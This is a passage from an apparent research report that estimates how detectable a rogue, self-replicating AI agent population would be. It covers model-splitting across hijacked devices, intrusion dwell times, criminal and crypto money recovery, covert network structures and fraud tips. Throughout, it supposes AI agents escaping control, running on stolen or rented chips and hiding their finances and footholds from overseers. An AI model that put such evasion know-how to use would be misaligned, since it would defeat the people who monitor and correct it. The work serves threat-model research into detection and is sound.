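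Several devices could each hold a few of the model's layers, the stages that process each token in turn. Each device would have to pass its results to the next over the internet. The table shows what this would involve for Qwen3.6-27B, Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. The figures are based on 4-bit weights and 50 milliseconds for each transfer between devices, and exclude computation time.

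| Model | Memory for weights | TV boxes with 1 GB free | Delay per token on TV boxes | PCs with a 24 GB graphics card | Data sent between neighbours per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 14 | 0.7 seconds | 1 | 10 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | 203 | 10 seconds | 9 | 33 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 500 GB | 500 | 25 seconds | 21 | 14 GB |

The number of devices is a minimum, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The data figures come from the size of the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, at two bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 405B, the list has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes per token.

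At 10 seconds per token, a 500-token message would take nearly an hour and a half. Splitting each layer across devices, instead of giving each device whole layers, would not help, because the devices would have to exchange results about twice per layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so every token would need about 252 exchanges.

Home devices also go offline. If each PC were online 90% of the time, independently of the others, all nine PCs in the Llama chain would be online together only 39% of the time, and all 21 in the Kimi chain only 11%. Spare machines could replace those that are offline, but each would need its own copy of part of the model, which means more large downloads.

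The traffic between devices could expose such a network. *Signals in the Noise* estimated that a very active agent can use 5 million tokens a day. At that rate, each PC on the Llama chain would send about 164 GB a day to the next one, roughly as much data as 55 hours of high-definition video. Most households download far more than they upload, so a PC that uploaded that much every day would stand out, even if the traffic was encrypted.

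It is less certain that anyone would act on this. Residential proxies, which also send strangers' traffic through home connections, are very common. Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf targeted. Krebs on Security notes that most people have no easy way to tell whether a device in their home is infected. Internet providers can check more easily, but they would need a reason to treat heavy uploading as a security problem.

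A good gaming PC is the main exception to these limits. It can hold a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B by itself, so the model can run without traffic between devices. The owner might notice the noise, heat and slow games, but there would be much less for a network telescope or an internet provider to detect. Weaker devices could still relay messages, or could send queries to a model elsewhere, as most of the infected machines did in the AI worm experiment.

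## How long intruders stay undetected in networks

Investigators can often measure dwell time, the period from an intruder's entry to its discovery, for break-ins at companies and public bodies. Counts of botnets don't measure how long each hijacked machine goes unnoticed.

The longest series of figures comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Its yearly report, M-Trends, covers targeted attacks that its staff investigated, so a break-in enters the data only if somebody discovers it and Mandiant investigates it.

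Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) measures dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, from the first evidence of the intruder on the victim's network. If the victim no longer has its older records, the intruder may have arrived earlier, which would make the measured dwell time too short. Mandiant uses the median because a few extreme cases would distort an average. Dwell times in 2017 ranged from less than a week to more than 2,000 days.

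*M-Trends 2022* (Mandiant, 2022) lists the medians for 2011 to 2021. The next two medians come from Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023) and *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024). The last two come from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) and *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026).

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Share of intrusions that victims found themselves |
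|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The years are approximate, because some editions cover October to September and the 2021 figure covers 15 months. The medians also depend on which company's cases they cover. Trustwave, another security company, found medians of 80.5 days in 2015 and 49 days in 2016, about half of Mandiant's figures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days*.

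### Better defence or noisier attackers

Victims who find an intruder themselves usually do so sooner than those who hear about it from someone else. In 2015, the median dwell time was 56 days for the first group and 320 days for the second. The share of victims who found their own intruders rose from 6% in 2011 to 47% in 2015, which probably explains some of the early fall in dwell time. After 2015 the share showed no clear trend, but the overall median kept falling because both kinds of discovery became faster. By 2021, the median was 18 days for victims who found the intruder themselves and 28 days for those who heard from someone else.

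Mandiant says police and other outsiders are spotting intrusions sooner and warning victims more quickly. But its 2021 figures also count a ransom note as an outside notification, so attackers who revealed themselves helped lower the median time to detection for intrusions reported from outside. In Kutscher's figures for 2024, which separate the two, the median was 26 days when an outside party warned the victim and five days when the attacker did.

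Most of these attackers use ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They have to contact the victim to collect a ransom. In 2021, ransomware accounted for 23% of Mandiant's cases. Its median dwell time was five days, compared with 36 days for all other cases, which brought the overall median down to 21 days.

That is a large difference for one year, but it explains little of the fall since 2011. Mandiant's *M-Trends An Evolving Threat*, which covers 2011, describes mainly cases of economic espionage and crimes such as credit card theft. Even excluding ransomware cases, the median fell by 91% between 2011 and 2021.

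Ransomware also can't explain why the median halved again between 2021 and 2023. It made up 23% of cases in both years, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) gives it the same five-day median in 2023 as in 2021. Other intrusions must therefore have come to light faster in 2023. Google Cloud partly attributed that year's drop from 16 to 10 days to an increase in ransomware from 18% to 23% of cases, but this only returned ransomware to its 2021 share.

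Faster discovery could reflect better monitoring, or Mandiant's caseload could have shifted from patient spies toward criminals who act quickly. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days in 2025. If every case in 2011 had been espionage, the median for espionage would have fallen from 416 days to 122, or 71%, instead of the 97% in the headline figures. The real 2011 caseload was mixed, so the improvement against spies is uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than 97%.

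A shorter dwell time doesn't always mean less harm. SecurityWeek reports that successful ransomware attacks rose rapidly while dwell times were falling. A ransom note may alert a victim to an intruder quickly, but only after the harm is done. Google Cloud says that Mandiant's red teams, which break into clients' networks to test them, need five to seven days on average to reach their goals. Even a median dwell time of 10 days would give them enough time.

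### Intruders who stay for months or years

Espionage intrusions in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, almost nine times the median for all cases. The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities.

Some intruders stay undetected much longer. Those in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an attacker return), went undetected for an average of 393 days. SecurityWeek reported that the longest case Mandiant saw in 2013 had lasted six years and three months. In 2017, the longest in the Asia-Pacific region had lasted 2,085 days, or nearly six years.

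These long stays partly depend on where the intruder is. Companies usually monitor laptops and servers with software that records what programs do and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Routers and the gateways that employees use to connect from home generally can't run this software, and they have little storage, so they keep few records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that work from such devices and can collect passwords and other data passing through them without touching a monitored computer.

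Companies that keep records often delete them after 90 days. An investigator who finds an intruder after 393 days may be unable to tell how it got in or what it took. Mandiant recommends sending records from network devices to central storage and keeping some of them for at least a year.

### Detection becomes less likely with time

The 2021 data show how uneven detection is. Defenders found 37% of the intrusions within a week and 55% within 30 days, but 8% lasted more than a year and 4% more than 700 days. These shares give an average detection rate for each period:

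rate = ln(share undetected at the start ÷ share undetected at the end) ÷ number of days,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Days since entry | Undetected at the start | Undetected at the end | Detection rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 100% | 63% | 6.6% |
| 7 to 30 | 63% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 30 to 365 | 45% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 365 to 700 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |

An intruder that had gone undetected for a year was about 30 times less likely to be found on a given day than one that had just arrived. In Mandiant's data, about one intrusion in 12 went undetected for a year. If the detection rate had been constant, with the same median time to detection of 21 days, only about one in 170,000 would have.

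In the Asia-Pacific region, the median intrusion in 2021 went undetected for only 21 days, but 13% had gone undetected for more than three years. Mandiant's explanation is that an intrusion can remain undetected if defenders miss it at first. One reason is that defenders find the careless intruders first, which leaves the careful ones and those in poorly monitored networks. The evidence may also disappear as old records expire.

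### The intrusions that nobody found

The daily rates above are too high for intrusions in general, and the medians are too low, because the data leave out every intruder that nobody has caught. If, for every 100 intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2021, another 85 had lasted more than a year and never been discovered, the true median would have been more than a year instead of 21 days. Nobody knows the real number of undiscovered intrusions.

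Several discoveries suggest that many intrusions go undetected. In 2011, Mandiant handled a record number of cases that came to light while one company was absorbing another. A decade later, it investigated attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in which a criminal group's cryptocurrency mining software led to the discovery of two state-backed groups in the same networks, which the victims might otherwise have continued to miss.

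Finding more old intrusions can make dwell times appear worse. The median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to police forces warning more victims. The police had uncovered old attacks, and in many of them the attackers were still active.

The global median rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, but the rise is hard to interpret. Kutscher thinks it probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defences. Mandiant also had many espionage and North Korean cases that year, and the medians can't show whether there were more of these intrusions or defenders had become better at finding them.

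Mandiant also calculates each year's median from the cases it investigated that year, whenever the break-ins began. An intruder that enters a network in 2025 and goes undetected for three years won't appear in the figures until 2028.

### From one network to many

Dwell time describes one victim's network, but a rogue AI population could have copies in many networks. Spreading out makes the first discovery come sooner but makes it much harder to find every copy. Suppose a population had copies in 50 networks, each with a constant detection rate and a median dwell time of 14 days, and made no new copies. If discoveries were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one victim detected the intrusion within a day, but less than a one in 300,000 chance that all 50 did so within 30 days.

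The first discovery might not reveal much. Dwell time ends when a victim notices an intrusion, which is only the first of the five events that "detection" can mean. The victim might remove the agent as ordinary malware, much as the German wiki's moderator deleted posts as spam, and never tell the other 49 victims.

Removing an intruder from even one network can be difficult. At a technology company that Mandiant investigated in 2011, attackers had compromised 63 of about 30,000 machines. Only 12 of these contained malware, so a search for malware alone would have missed the other 51. Mandiant also says that state-backed attackers often return to the same victim after losing access.

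Defenders can shrink a population that would otherwise double every 10 days only if the average foothold lasts less than about 14 days. For a population that would double every 100 days, the limit is about 144 days. A few very long intrusions make the average much higher than the median. The 2021 shares imply an average of at least 67 days, more than three times the median. If rogue agents lasted that long, the faster population would keep growing, while defenders might be able to shrink the slower one. Spies' intrusions last a median of 122 days, which implies an average of about 176 days if the detection rate is constant, and longer if it falls with time. If rogue agents lasted as long as spies, even the slower population would probably grow.

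But agents running on hijacked chips would probably be easier to notice than spies. A spy can work from a router, but a full copy of an agent needs a server with AI chips, which the owner can usually monitor and has good reason to check for unexpected use. Cryptocurrency miners also take computing power, and in the Exchange cases the mining exposed the other intruders. An agent could keep a hidden foothold on a less powerful device and run its model elsewhere, but it would then need another source of computing power.

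The speed of AI agents could get them detected sooner, but it could also let them do more before they are detected. Hugging Face probably noticed its intruders within about a day after they first ran commands on one of its servers, far sooner than the usual 14 days, but by then they may already have gained administrator-level access. In Palisade's experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, an intruder that went undetected for 14 days would have time for at least 336 attempts in a row, so the supply of vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably limit its spread before detection did.

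## How much criminal money escapes detection

A rogue AI population that rented its chips would need a steady income of several million dollars a month to run a thousand copies of a mid-sized model. Criminals move far more than that every day, and how often investigators find their money gives a rough idea of how well a rogue population could hide its finances.

Four different things can happen to a suspicious payment:

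- a bank or crypto exchange flags it
- an official investigates it
- an authority freezes or seizes the money
- a court confiscates the money

*The Other Side of the Coin* (2023), by the EU's police agency Europol, defines freezing as temporarily stopping the owner from moving or spending the money. Seizure is also temporary, but it can put the money in government custody as well. Only confiscation takes the money away permanently. Europol and most other bodies publish figures for seizures and confiscations, which leave out criminal money that was detected but not stopped.

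### Why most reports lead nowhere

Banks' duties largely follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. According to *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), the main duties are to check who customers are, keep records for at least five years, and report suspicious transactions to a national office called a financial intelligence unit.

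Many countries now put similar duties on crypto exchanges. The "travel rule" requires an exchange to pass on the sender's and recipient's identities with a transfer. FATF (2026) found that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed travel rule laws, up from 73% a year earlier. Many had not yet put the laws into practice, and organised crime groups were moving billions of dollars through the gaps.

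Most reports of suspicious activity produce no results, partly because banks have good reason to report too much. A bank may be penalized for missing a criminal but loses little by reporting an honest customer. Criminal payments are also rare. Suppose 1% of payments are criminal, and a bank's software flags 90% of those along with 5% of honest payments. Only about 15% of the flagged payments would then be criminal. Investigators have to work out which ones, often with records from several countries, and the criminals may have moved the money by then.

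Even a correct report of money laundering might not expose a rogue AI population. Investigators could conclude that the account holder was laundering money and never learn that an AI agent was using the account.

### What share the authorities take

In a widely cited global estimate for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Pietschmann and Walker calculated that seizures amounted to about 0.2% of the money criminals laundered. US State Department data showed seizures of about $3.1 billion in 38 of 62 countries in 2010 or the latest year available. Pietschmann and Walker compared this with the $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of the world's GDP, that they estimated from earlier studies had been laundered in 2009.

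Pietschmann and Walker estimated that 2.1% to 4% of GDP was laundered, which would put the share seized between 0.13% and 0.25%. The true uncertainty is larger, since they say that no method of estimating money laundering is a gold standard.

The seizure figure is also doubtful. More than 80% of the $3.1 billion came from North America, leaving at most about $0.6 billion for everywhere else. Yet Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimated that EU countries alone seized or froze €2.4 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. The two studies may have counted different kinds of cases, but adding Europe's seizures would nearly double the global share while still leaving it well below 1%.

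Europol compared its €2.4 billion with an academic estimate that illicit markets in the EU generated €110 billion a year, and got 2.2%. It put final confiscations at 1.1%. The common claim that criminals keep about 99% of their profits comes from these figures.

The calculation involved a lot of extrapolation, because only 21 national offices supplied seizure figures and only 15 supplied confiscation figures. To get an average, Europol left out the highest and lowest figures for each year. The highest figure ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion, so each year one office reported more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. Adding the highest figures back would raise the share seized from 2.2% to about 8%.

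Courts usually confiscate assets three to six years after police seize them, so the seizure and confiscation totals for a given year cover different cases. The confiscation statistics also leave out seized money that goes back to victims before a final judgment. Europol itself warned that many estimates of criminal profits are "mythical numbers" whose data and methods are unclear.

Europol's later study found that 24 EU countries seized at least €4.1 billion a year on average in 2020 and 2021. It compared this with estimates of €92 billion to €188 billion for the yearly profits of nine criminal markets.

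| Area and period | Seized or frozen | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, about 2010 | $3.1 billion | $1.6 trillion laundered | 0.2% |
| EU, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion a year | €110 billion in proceeds | 2.2% |
| EU, 2020–2021 | At least €4.1 billion a year | €92–188 billion in profits | 2.2–4.4% |

Europol nevertheless concluded that the true share in 2020 and 2021 was below 2%, because it thought even €188 billion was too low. One reason was that a single operation had seized almost €900 million. A share below 2% would mean criminals made more than €205 billion a year.

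A rogue population that lost 2% of its income would grow almost as fast. But a criminal group is probably more likely to lose either nothing or a large part of its money than to lose a steady 2%. The chance of a large loss therefore matters more to a single population than the average loss does, and none of these studies measured that chance.

The figures also cover an economy that uses a lot of cash, the item police seized most often. AI agents can't carry cash without a human helper, so nearly all of a rogue population's payments would leave an electronic record. This could make the population easier to trace than a drug gang with the same income.

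### Cryptocurrency is visible but hard to recover

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a ledger where anyone can look up the amount and the addresses that sent and received it. The addresses are strings of characters, not names, so an analyst needs other evidence of who controls them.

The *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) by TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, estimates that illicit actors received $158 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. The 2025 total was 1.2% of the activity TRM could link to known services and wallets. About $93 billion of it went to sanctioned organisations and places, mostly through a Russian rouble-based token. Much of the increase came from new sanctions and better identification of addresses, so the figures don't show that crypto crime more than doubled.

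TRM adds the money stolen in hacks to the payments that reached addresses it has linked to illicit groups. It treats the total as a minimum because it can't count payments to criminals whose addresses nobody has identified. A rogue AI population that traded from an unidentified address would not appear in the total.

Estimates of a year's illicit payments grow for years afterwards as analysts identify more addresses. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, first counted $24.2 billion for 2023. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), published a year later, raised that figure to $46.1 billion. TRM's figure for 2023 rose from $34.8 billion to more than $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*, and TRM's own 2026 report gives $73.3 billion. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. Still, Chainalysis's first count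 included only about half, by value, of the illicit payments it knew about a year later. Over the same length of time, a rogue AI population that doubled every 100 days would grow about 13-fold.

The companies also disagree about what to count. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chainalysis traced $16.1 billion to Chinese-language laundering networks in 2025. TRM Labs put Chinese-language escrow and underground banking services at more than $103 billion.

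#### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit knew about the theft almost at once, and analysts followed the money in public.

| State of the stolen money | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.6% |
| "Gone dark" | 20% | 27.6% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.8% |

Two months after the theft, analysts could still trace almost $1 billion, but companies and authorities had frozen only about $54 million. In the seven weeks between the ForkLog reports, the share of the money that analysts could no longer trace rose by about eight percentage points, while the frozen share rose by less than one.

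In June 2025, FATF reported that 3.8% of the money stolen from Bybit had been "recovered", though this may be the same money that had been reported as frozen. The case was still ongoing in August 2026, when Bybit (2026) announced a US lawsuit against North Korea and a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets.

Seeing the money was not enough to stop it, because nobody can block a transfer of bitcoin or ether on the blockchain itself. The money can usually be stopped only when it reaches a company that holds it for a customer. Stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, are an important exception because the companies that issue them can often freeze them at any address.

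That may explain why the response to a bigger theft in 2026 went better. Stone (2026) reports in *Binance Hack Money* that hackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on about 29 October. By 12 November, US agencies and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). That is about 45% of the stolen money, or 40% if the theft was worth $6.7 billion, the figure in TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*.

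The money then had to go through the courts. A judge had approved the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion of it by 12 November, but nobody had got any back by 16 November, as Stone notes. A week later, prosecutors began a case to confiscate more than $1.1 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). That money was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin (Casiano, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, 2026), whereas the Bybit hackers had taken mostly ether.

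### Large sums and small payments

Detection probably becomes more likely as the amount rises. FATF recommends that banks check identities for transactions above set thresholds, and that countries consider having banks report every currency transaction above a fixed amount. Police also put more effort into large cases. The €900 million operation that Europol mentions was worth more than a fifth of what EU countries seized in an average year, and US authorities obtained a court order in the Binance case within two weeks.

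This evidence has a selection effect, because large cases are also the ones that get into the news. It shows that authorities pursue the large sums they know about, but it can't show how many they never find.

Splitting money into many small payments doesn't necessarily hide it either. Bybit's hackers converted 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets, each holding roughly $150,000. Within two weeks, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published the exact number of wallets. But the analysts knew which address the money had started from. Someone looking for a rogue population with no known theft wouldn't have that starting point.

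Renting chips for a thousand copies for a year would cost less than 0.05% of the illicit crypto that TRM counted in 2025, too little to stand out in the total. The payments would stand out more to a single bank or exchange, especially if they grew quickly. Spending that doubles every 10 days is eight times higher after a month, and few new businesses grow that fast. Splitting the payments among many accounts would make each account look less unusual, but investigators who understood one account could search for others like it, as the wiki researchers did with posts.

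Investigators also have more time to find old payments than old break-ins, because banks keep records for years and a public ledger is permanent. This helps them identify who was responsible, but they may do so too late to stop a population that grows quickly.

### Where income would meet an identity check

| Point | Who might check or notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Income in ordinary money | Bank, payment company | Hold the payment, report it, close the account |
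| Savings in stablecoins | The issuer, which sees an address but often no name | Freeze the coins |
| Changing crypto into ordinary money | Exchange | Freeze the money, give its records to the police |
| Renting chips | Cloud company | Switch off the machines |
| Buying chips | Seller | Refuse the sale, tell the police where the chips went |

An agent paid in ordinary money would need an account with a bank or payment company, and would be checked when it opened one. An agent paid in cryptocurrency might not be checked until it tried to spend the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the places where people exchange cryptocurrency for other money or goods as the main points of control. The paper adds that these controls have gaps, and that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need to use an exchange. One new payment standard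 already lets websites charge AI agents directly in stablecoins.

TRM's figures suggest that checks have an effect but mostly push criminal money to other services. Flows between sanctioned groups and centralised exchanges, which hold customers' money and usually check identities, fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025. Flows through decentralised services and ones with weak or no checks rose by more than 200%. TRM thinks better monitoring by the large exchanges is one reason.

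#### Whether spending is riskier than earning

A population's purchases would probably expose it more than its income. It could earn money in many ways, and Marino and Juels argue that a rogue AI's routine crypto trading might not stand out from everyone else's. But it would have to spend much of that money on computing power, which relatively few companies supply, and those companies know where the chips are. A payment to a cloud company can lead investigators to the machines running the agents, while a profitable trade leads only to a crypto address.

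Pietschmann and Walker's comparison with drugs offers some further support. Authorities seized more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, but perhaps 0.2% of laundered money. Physical goods may be easier to intercept than payments. The comparison is weak, though, because owning cocaine is nearly always illegal, while buying chips is usually legal.

That is also the main reply to the argument about purchases. A cloud company would see what looks like an ordinary customer buying an ordinary service, and Marino and Juels point out that a supplier of computing power may not know its customer is an AI agent. A population running on stolen chips wouldn't have to buy computing power at all.

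Income can also be the more conspicuous side. Stealing from an exchange brings in a lot of money, but the victim starts looking for it immediately. Some fraud victims will also complain. Even honest agents can attract attention by mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

Purchases are probably a greater risk than income for a rogue AI population that earns its money by trading or lawful work, while income is probably the greater risk for one that steals. In both cases, purchases matter more for suppression, because a cloud company can switch off the machines it rents out.

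Freezing a rogue AI population's money could also shut down some of its copies. A criminal gang can wait out a court case, but copies on rented computers stop running soon after the population stops paying rent. The exchange that froze the money wouldn't need to know that its customer was an AI. The effect would depend on how much of the money was in one place and how quickly the population could earn more.

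The two large thefts suggest that a freeze would often miss much of the money. More than half of the Binance money was still not frozen after two weeks. By April 2025, about $390 million of the Bybit money could no longer be traced. That is enough to rent chips for roughly 5,500 to 8,800 copies of a mid-sized model for a year, if cloud companies would accept it.

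## Human contacts and the structure of covert networks

Banks and cloud companies mostly see accounts and payments. A person who worked for a rogue AI population, sold to it or lost money to it would see more, and could tell somebody. Criminals, spies and banned political movements have long faced the same risk of exposure, and researchers have studied how they organise themselves in response.

Much of this research concerns the efficiency-security tradeoff. Members of a covert network need links to one another to share plans, money and warnings. But each link is a risk, because investigators who catch one member can use that member's links to find others.

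### A star, a ring and a fully connected group

Suppose six people work together in secret. In a star, one person at the centre knows the other five, who don't know one another. In a ring, each person knows only their two neighbours. In a fully connected group, everybody knows everybody. The police are equally likely to catch any of the six, and they then identify everyone that person knows.

| Structure | Links | Average steps for a message between two people | People exposed by one arrest, on average | People exposed at worst |
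|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Ring | 6 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The fully connected group communicates fastest, but any arrest exposes all of it. The star does slightly better than the ring on both averages, though it loses everyone if the police catch the person at the centre.

These figures assume that investigators stop at the first person's contacts. If they keep following contacts from person to person, all three groups lose everybody. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) makes the same point with an example in which four people are as vulnerable in a ring as in a fully connected group. Having few contacts gives little protection against a persistent investigator unless parts of the network are also disconnected from each other, which is the usual argument for cells.

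### What the theory predicts

*The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2008) treats the choice of structure as a bargaining problem between secrecy and efficiency. One way to compare structures is to score each on both and multiply the scores. Efficiency is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two people. Secrecy is the average share of the group that stays hidden after one arrest.

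Investigators may not find all of a caught person's links, so let p be the chance that they find each one. For six people, the combined scores are

fully connected: 5(1 − p)/6

star: (3 − p)/6.

The fully connected group and the star score equally when p is one half. Below that, the fully connected group scores higher, and above it the star does. The ring never scores highest. Better investigators should therefore push covert groups towards fewer links, which would make them somewhat less able to coordinate.

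That result assumes that everyone is equally likely to be caught first. If people in more central positions run a higher risk, the best structure looks more like a set of cells. A related paper, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), concludes that networks balancing secrecy and efficiency in this way withstand the capture of their best-connected members well. Counterterrorism agencies often target those members first.

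Baccara and Bar-Isaac give a different reason for links. Members of a criminal group can't take one another to court, so each gives someone else incriminating information as a guarantee of good behaviour. One such link is enough to make a threat, and further links only add risk. When all members are about equally likely to be caught, the best arrangement is therefore either no links or separate pairs.

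When the risks differ widely, the best arrangement is a hierarchy around the safest members. In one example, the group gains 1 from each guarantee and loses 2 from each detection. Two of the four members have a 25% chance of detection, and the other two have a higher chance, β. Pairing the riskier two adds an expected loss of 2β(1 − β) for each of them, while linking one of them to the safer pair adds an expected loss of 7(1 − β)/8. Separate pairs are better until β passes 7/16, or about 44%.

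This implies that if watching everyone equally would lead a group to form pairs, the police can do better by leaving one member alone and watching the rest equally. The group then organises itself around the unwatched member, which is less efficient for the group than forming pairs. But this advice depends on the members knowing exactly how the police divide their attention, and real groups can only guess.

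### What real networks look like

The best-known early test concerns American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment, who secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. Executives including vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse appeared in court in Philadelphia in February 1961 (Geis, *White Collar Crime*). *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (Baker and Faulkner, 1993) reconstructed who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines.

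The turbine conspiracy was the most centralised of the three, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. Theories of legal business suggest that work on products as complicated as turbines goes best in decentralised organisations, but Baker and Faulkner attribute the conspiracy's centralisation to top executives' need to meet in person to make complex decisions in secret.

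Being central to a conspiracy raised a participant's chance of a guilty verdict the most, which fits the idea that links are dangerous. But taking part in a decentralised conspiracy also raised it, so decentralisation doesn't automatically protect members, at least once a case has reached court.

Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) compared a drug trafficking network with data that the analyst Valdis Krebs had collected on the attackers of 11 September 2001. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) summarises their argument that drug traffickers accept a more centralised, efficient network because they want quick returns, while people with an ideological goal can wait and so put security first.

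A rogue AI population that rents its chips would be closer to the traffickers, because it would need a steady income to keep running. But Crossley and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of group differ so clearly. Political movements also need money and quick decisions, and the Provisional IRA robbed banks and smuggled goods to pay for its campaign.

In *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) found that the network they studied became less centralised as the police targeted it. They suggest that this flexibility, which people usually take as a sign of resilience, may have contributed to the network's downfall.

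#### The suffragettes go underground

Crossley and colleagues compared Britain's suffragette movement before and after it became covert. At first the suffragettes broke the law to get arrested, because trials brought publicity. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to arson and bombing, and tried not to get caught.

A Home Office file lists 1,214 people who made 1,992 court appearances over the campaign between 1906 and 1914. The researchers counted two people as linked if they had appeared in court together, and divided the campaign into five phases.

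| Measure | Range over four phases, 1906–1912 | Final phase, 1913–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of links per person | 40–92 | 9 |
| Centralisation (100% for a star) | 23–48% | 14% |
| Average steps between connected people | 1.5–2.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of people in the largest connected group | 91–97% | 52% |

The network became sparser, less centralised and more fragmented, as expected from the tradeoff. The same changes appeared among the 75 people who were in court both before and during the covert phase, whose average number of links fell from 10 to about 3.

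Some of this change may have little to do with secrecy. A march on Parliament produced large groups of defendants, while arson needed only a few people. Suffragettes trying to escape may also have left only one of the group to be arrested. The movement's leadership was also in crisis at the time.

Among the suffragettes, 77% of the defendants in the final phase had not appeared in court before, and almost 99% of the links were new. This contradicts the common prediction that covert groups rely on people they already trust instead of bringing in new ones.

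Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Covert or Convenient?*, tested two rival accounts on six terrorist attack networks and found that the data contradicted both. One account holds that terrorists keep their connections to a minimum for security, and the other that a few members have very many connections.

The evidence shows no standard shape for investigators to look for. It also comes from networks that the authorities at least partly uncovered. Links they missed look the same in the data as links that never existed, so these networks may have been denser than they appear.

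### How often people give a fraud away

Workplace fraud provides better data on how secrets come out. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

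Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audits, the next most common means of detection, exposed 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Most of the fraudsters tried to hide what they were doing, for example by forging documents, but 11% of the frauds involved no concealment.

Tips expose many frauds, but often slowly. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median was the same for frauds exposed by a tip. Automated transaction monitoring caught far fewer frauds than tips did, but it caught them after a median of seven months. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report suspicions detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, although the organisations with reporting systems may also have had better controls in general.

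| Time before detection | Share of frauds | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The formula used earlier for network intrusions gives a detection rate of about 7% a month in the first year, 6% in the second and 4% over the next three. The rate falls much less than the 30-fold drop for intrusions, possibly because people keep getting new chances to notice a fraud, for example when a colleague covers for the fraudster during a holiday. The true rates are lower, because the survey leaves out undiscovered frauds. Since tips typically take about a year, they would help mainly against a rogue AI population that grew slowly.

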